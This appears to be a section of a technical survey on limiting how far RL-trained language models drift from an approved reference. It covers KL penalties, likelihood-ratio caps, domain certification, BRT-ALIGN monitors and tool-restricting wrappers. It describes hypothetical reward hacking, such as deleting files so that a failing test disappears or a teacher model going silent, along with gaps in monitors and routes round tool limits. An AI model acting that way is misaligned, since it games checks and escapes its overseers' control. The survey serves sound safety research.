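*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) mentions 0.04 as a common value of λ. At that value, making the deletion 10,000 times as likely carries a penalty of about 0.003 of reward. If deleting the files earns one extra point, perhaps because it makes a failing test disappear, the model gains 0.01 on average, about three times the penalty.

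Training would therefore push the probability even higher. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) restates a known result for rewards between 0 and 1 that, at the optimum, no response is more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the reference. This limits the likelihood ratio, but at λ = 0.04 the limit is about 72 billion. If the deletion earned the full reward and nothing else earned any, its probability would rise from one in a million to 99.999%. Limiting the ratio to 20 would require a λ of about 0.33. The result covers only the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

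The divergence developers measure is also an average over contexts. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a limit on this average, however small, does not limit the maximum. If a model has a divergence of 1 nat in one context out of 10,000 and hasn't changed anywhere else, the average is 0.0001 nats.

### When the reference is an imitation

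Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty has a deeper problem, because the reference is a model that imitates the people whose behavior we trust, not the people themselves. Suppose these people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. A learned model that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

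Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its training data, favoring those with shorter programs. For every explanation of how people behave, there is a rival in which they behave that way until some event that has never happened before, and then maximize the reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the data can't reduce the rival's weight relative to the original. If the rival's program is 20 bits longer, its relative weight is about one in a million. A learned model can then adopt the rival's behavior after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it runs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extremely slowly.

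No computer can run this imitator, so the experiment tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral. The learned model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral generated the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. The learned policy's design, rather than a penalty, limited its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

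With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies, because after several silences Mixtral predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat one.

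A budget of 10 nats can make a one-in-22,000 conversation nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring a student like this, so Mixtral probably overestimated how likely people are to do it. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, silences were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower, so they recommend counting total divergence instead of divergence per token.

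The experiment shows that a learned model can switch its reference into a simple pattern while diverging little from it, but not that the highest-reward behavior is usually simple, which the theorem also needs. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a limit on divergence from this reference also limits divergence from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such a reference.

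The gap between people and the model that imitates them matters less if engineers have tested and approved the reference model itself. But their tests would have to detect behavior as rare as the file deletion, which takes millions of trials.

### Whether developers still use the penalty

Many language models are trained without a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a language model, calls removing the penalty common practice and says that doing so didn't destabilize training or lead the model to over-optimize its reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

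*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps the penalty, but resets the reference to a newer version of the model during training, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the model that engineers approved. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a way to calculate the effect. If every round of training reaches its optimum, resetting the reference after each of ten rounds gives the same result as dividing λ by ten and keeping the original reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that even an active penalty may not work as written, because the usual way of adding it in GRPO, a popular training algorithm, pushes the model in a direction that differs systematically from the one the formula implies.

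Studies differ on how much harm this drift does. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text improved faster at reasoning without the penalty, but its reasoning later got worse, and it did worse on general tests throughout. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that how much a model forgets depends on its divergence from the original model on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, which would explain about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

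*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves a more reassuring theorem about training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. At the optimum, the change in a model's safety depends on the covariance between a response's safety and its success at the task. If unsafe responses are no more likely to succeed than safe ones, safety doesn't change. However, a deviation bound matters most in cases like the file-deletion example, where the unsafe response succeeds because it is unsafe.

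### Capping whole outputs

A hard limit on the likelihood ratio doesn't have the averaging problem. If no response is more than 20 times as likely as under the reference, then by the earlier inequality, no harmful event is more than 20 times as likely. But the limit has to apply to the whole output, because the ratios of successive tokens multiply. A limit of 1.01 per token allows a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, over 1,000 tokens. Keeping the total below 20 would require a limit of 1.003 per token.

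Popular training algorithms restrict per-token ratios, but only to keep the updated model close to a recent version of itself. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these rules as heuristics and proposes a cumulative budget that is stricter for early tokens because they affect all later ones. *UP* (2026) describes the GSPO algorithm as using a ratio for the whole response, adjusted for length. An adjusted ratio of 1.01 therefore still allows an unadjusted ratio of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens.

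Li, Liu and colleagues show that per-token limits guarantee little over long responses. They bound the error in a standard estimate of how much an update improves the average reward. In their example, with responses of 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound is 1,677. Their own best bound, which also uses divergence over the whole response, is 4.1. This is about 400 times tighter but still too large to be useful, because the average reward can't exceed 1.

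Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, enforce a cap after training instead. Their system, VALID, is for chatbots that should stick to one subject. It combines a general model with a small *guide model* trained only on that subject. The general model proposes a response, and the system divides the probability that model gives the response by the probability the guide gives it. If the ratio exceeds a limit that grows with the response's length, the system rejects the response and tries again, up to T times, then declines to answer.

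The proof is short. The system can return a response only if the general model proposes it and the ratio is within the limit. For every prompt, the probability of a response y with N tokens is therefore at most

T · cᴺ · π_guide(y)

where c is the permitted ratio per token. No jailbreak can raise this limit, because the guide never sees the prompt. Suppose c is 4, T is 1, and the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic response a probability of 1% each. A ten-token response of this kind then has a probability of at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

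In a test on medical questions, the general model answered 73.4% correctly without the cap. When Emde and colleagues required every off-topic response in their test set to have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. A limit of 1 in 10 billion reduced it to 47.7%. The theorem caps each exact wording separately, and there are so many possible wordings that it gives no useful limit on the total chance of going off topic. The guide also can't detect whether a response suits the question. The system might accept "once a year" as an answer about how often to shower because it is a good answer about how often to file tax returns.

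An engineer could enforce a similar cap relative to the approved reference model by running both models and multiplying the likelihood ratios of the tokens written so far. Before each token, the system checks whether any choice would take the product above 20. If not, the learned model picks the token. Otherwise the reference picks it, which leaves the product unchanged. Every output is therefore at most 20 times as likely as under the reference. This resembles Simplex switching, with a cap on the product in place of a recoverable set.

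The same argument covers an agent's whole run. Websites and people don't add to the product as long as their responses depend only on the history, not on which model produced it. Any event during the run, including consequences nobody has modeled, is then at most 20 times as likely as if the reference had acted alone. But a factor of 20 allows only about 3 nats of divergence over the whole run. If the two models diverge by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the learned model reaches that limit in about 300 tokens, and the reference then generates most of the remaining tokens. Prinster and colleagues' method could help choose the cap from data, but it wouldn't let the learned model act for longer under the same cap.

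### BRT-ALIGN

Karnik and Bansal's BRT-ALIGN applies backward reachable tubes to text, using the reduced state described earlier, taken from layer 20 of the model. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and l is 0.5 minus this probability. As before, V is the lowest future value of l, here assuming the model always picks its most probable token. A two-layer network trained on recorded responses estimates V.

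The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated V is zero or negative. On Llama2-7b, it caught 98% of the responses that turned out to be offensive and passed 75% of the others. About 14% of this model's responses on one test set were offensive, and at that rate about six in ten alarms would be false. Across the five models tested, the alarm came on average 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text. A simpler version, which learns only from how each response ends, caught 96% and passed 84% on Llama2-7b, but raised the alarm later.

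If V falls to a threshold, the steering rule samples small random changes to the representation and applies the one with the highest estimated V before the model generates its next token. Steering made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive responses inoffensive, depending on the model. The responses also became less related to their prompts. In one example, steering replaced a disturbing passage with one about imagining yourself as a snowstorm.

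The same classifier defined failure in training and evaluated these results, so text it wrongly passes counts as a success. There is no soundness proof. V is an estimate, and choosing the change with the highest estimated value favors states where V is overestimated. The network also learned V from unsteered text, and deployed models often don't pick the most probable token every time.

BRT-ALIGN, like the safety filters for robots, measures distance from failure rather than from a reference policy. A running product of likelihood ratios seems better for monitoring deviation, since the system can calculate it exactly when it has both models' probabilities.

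### Bounding the probability of passing a check

The search by Wadhwa and colleagues described earlier produces proofs, but it is better at proving that a model is risky than that it is safe. In the coding test, it proved that a response was at least 90% likely to pass the security check for only 19 to 59 of 300 prompts, depending on the model. For 97 to 155 prompts, it proved that the likelihood was below 90%.

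Wadhwa and colleagues extend the result to many prompts by sampling. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test gave each of the five models more than a 10% chance of revealing a real email address. The result for each prompt is proved, but the 42% is a statistical estimate that applies only to prompts drawn in the same way.

In two models that write out their reasoning before answering, 22% and 49% of the reasoning texts that contained a draft of secure code led to answers that the search proved risky. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these risky answers.

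*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) analyzes a much smaller model that plans how to manufacture a part. Its vocabulary has 53 tokens, and there are only 7,840 possible part descriptions, so an engineer could check every one. For each description, the paper's tool builds a tree of possible plans and cuts off unlikely branches. As in the search above, this gives an interval for the probability of a valid plan, and the interval's width is the total probability of the cut branches.

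One version of the model had scored 100% on its ordinary test, in which it always picks the most probable token. Spieker and colleagues found that over 9% of its probability went to other plans, which it would sometimes produce if it sampled its tokens. They also warn that a violation may be in a branch the tool has cut, so finding none in the tree doesn't prove there are none.

For larger models, these intervals can be too wide to be useful. *Lumos* (2025) proved that a model with 3 billion parameters had between a 4% and 95% chance of responding safely to one prompt under jailbreak attempts.

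An engineer can turn such intervals into a deviation bound by analyzing both models on the same prompt. If the reference passes with probability between 90% and 94%, and the learned model with probability between 85% and 92%, the learned model's probability of passing is at most nine percentage points lower and at most two points higher. The bound is useful only if both intervals are narrow, and even then the models could write very different responses that pass equally often.

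### Restricting what the agent's tools can do

*MMLA* (2026) points out that a KL limit measured during training doesn't automatically control an agent's tool calls or their side effects. A more direct approach is to put a small program between the model and its tools. The model can write anything, but the program carries out only calls that are on a short list and meet conditions an engineer has written.

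The payment system in the earlier example rejects any payment above $500, but the agent can still make a hundred payments of $500. Suppose the system also records the total S spent today and allows a payment a only if S + a is at most $2,000. The total starts at zero, and every permitted payment keeps it within the limit, so it can never exceed $2,000. The states with S at or below $2,000 form an invariant set. The proof holds for any language model and any prompt because it depends only on how the system records and checks payments.

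The proof assumes that the agent can make payments only through the program. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands, it might find the company's bank password and pay someone directly. The program also has to check and record each payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, with $400 left in the day's budget, it could approve two $300 payments at the same moment, checking each against the old total.

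Restricted tools also make it possible to define ε again, because the distance between two orders for the same part is the difference in quantity. Suppose an approved rule orders half of any shortfall below a target stock level each day, and orders arrive overnight. A language model proposes different quantities, perhaps because it has read about a coming shortage, and the program clips each proposal to within ten units of the rule's order for the current stock, so ε is 10. While the stock stays between zero and the target, the rule halves any gap between two stock levels each day, so ρ is 0.5. Each extra unit ordered adds one unit of stock, so L is 1. By the tube formula, the stock stays within 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 units of what the rule alone would have produced, for as long as the agent runs.

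This bound is as strong as those for simple controllers, but it covers only the stock. It also assumes that sales are the same whichever policy places the orders. If the agent can also email customers, it can change sales, and the bound no longer holds.
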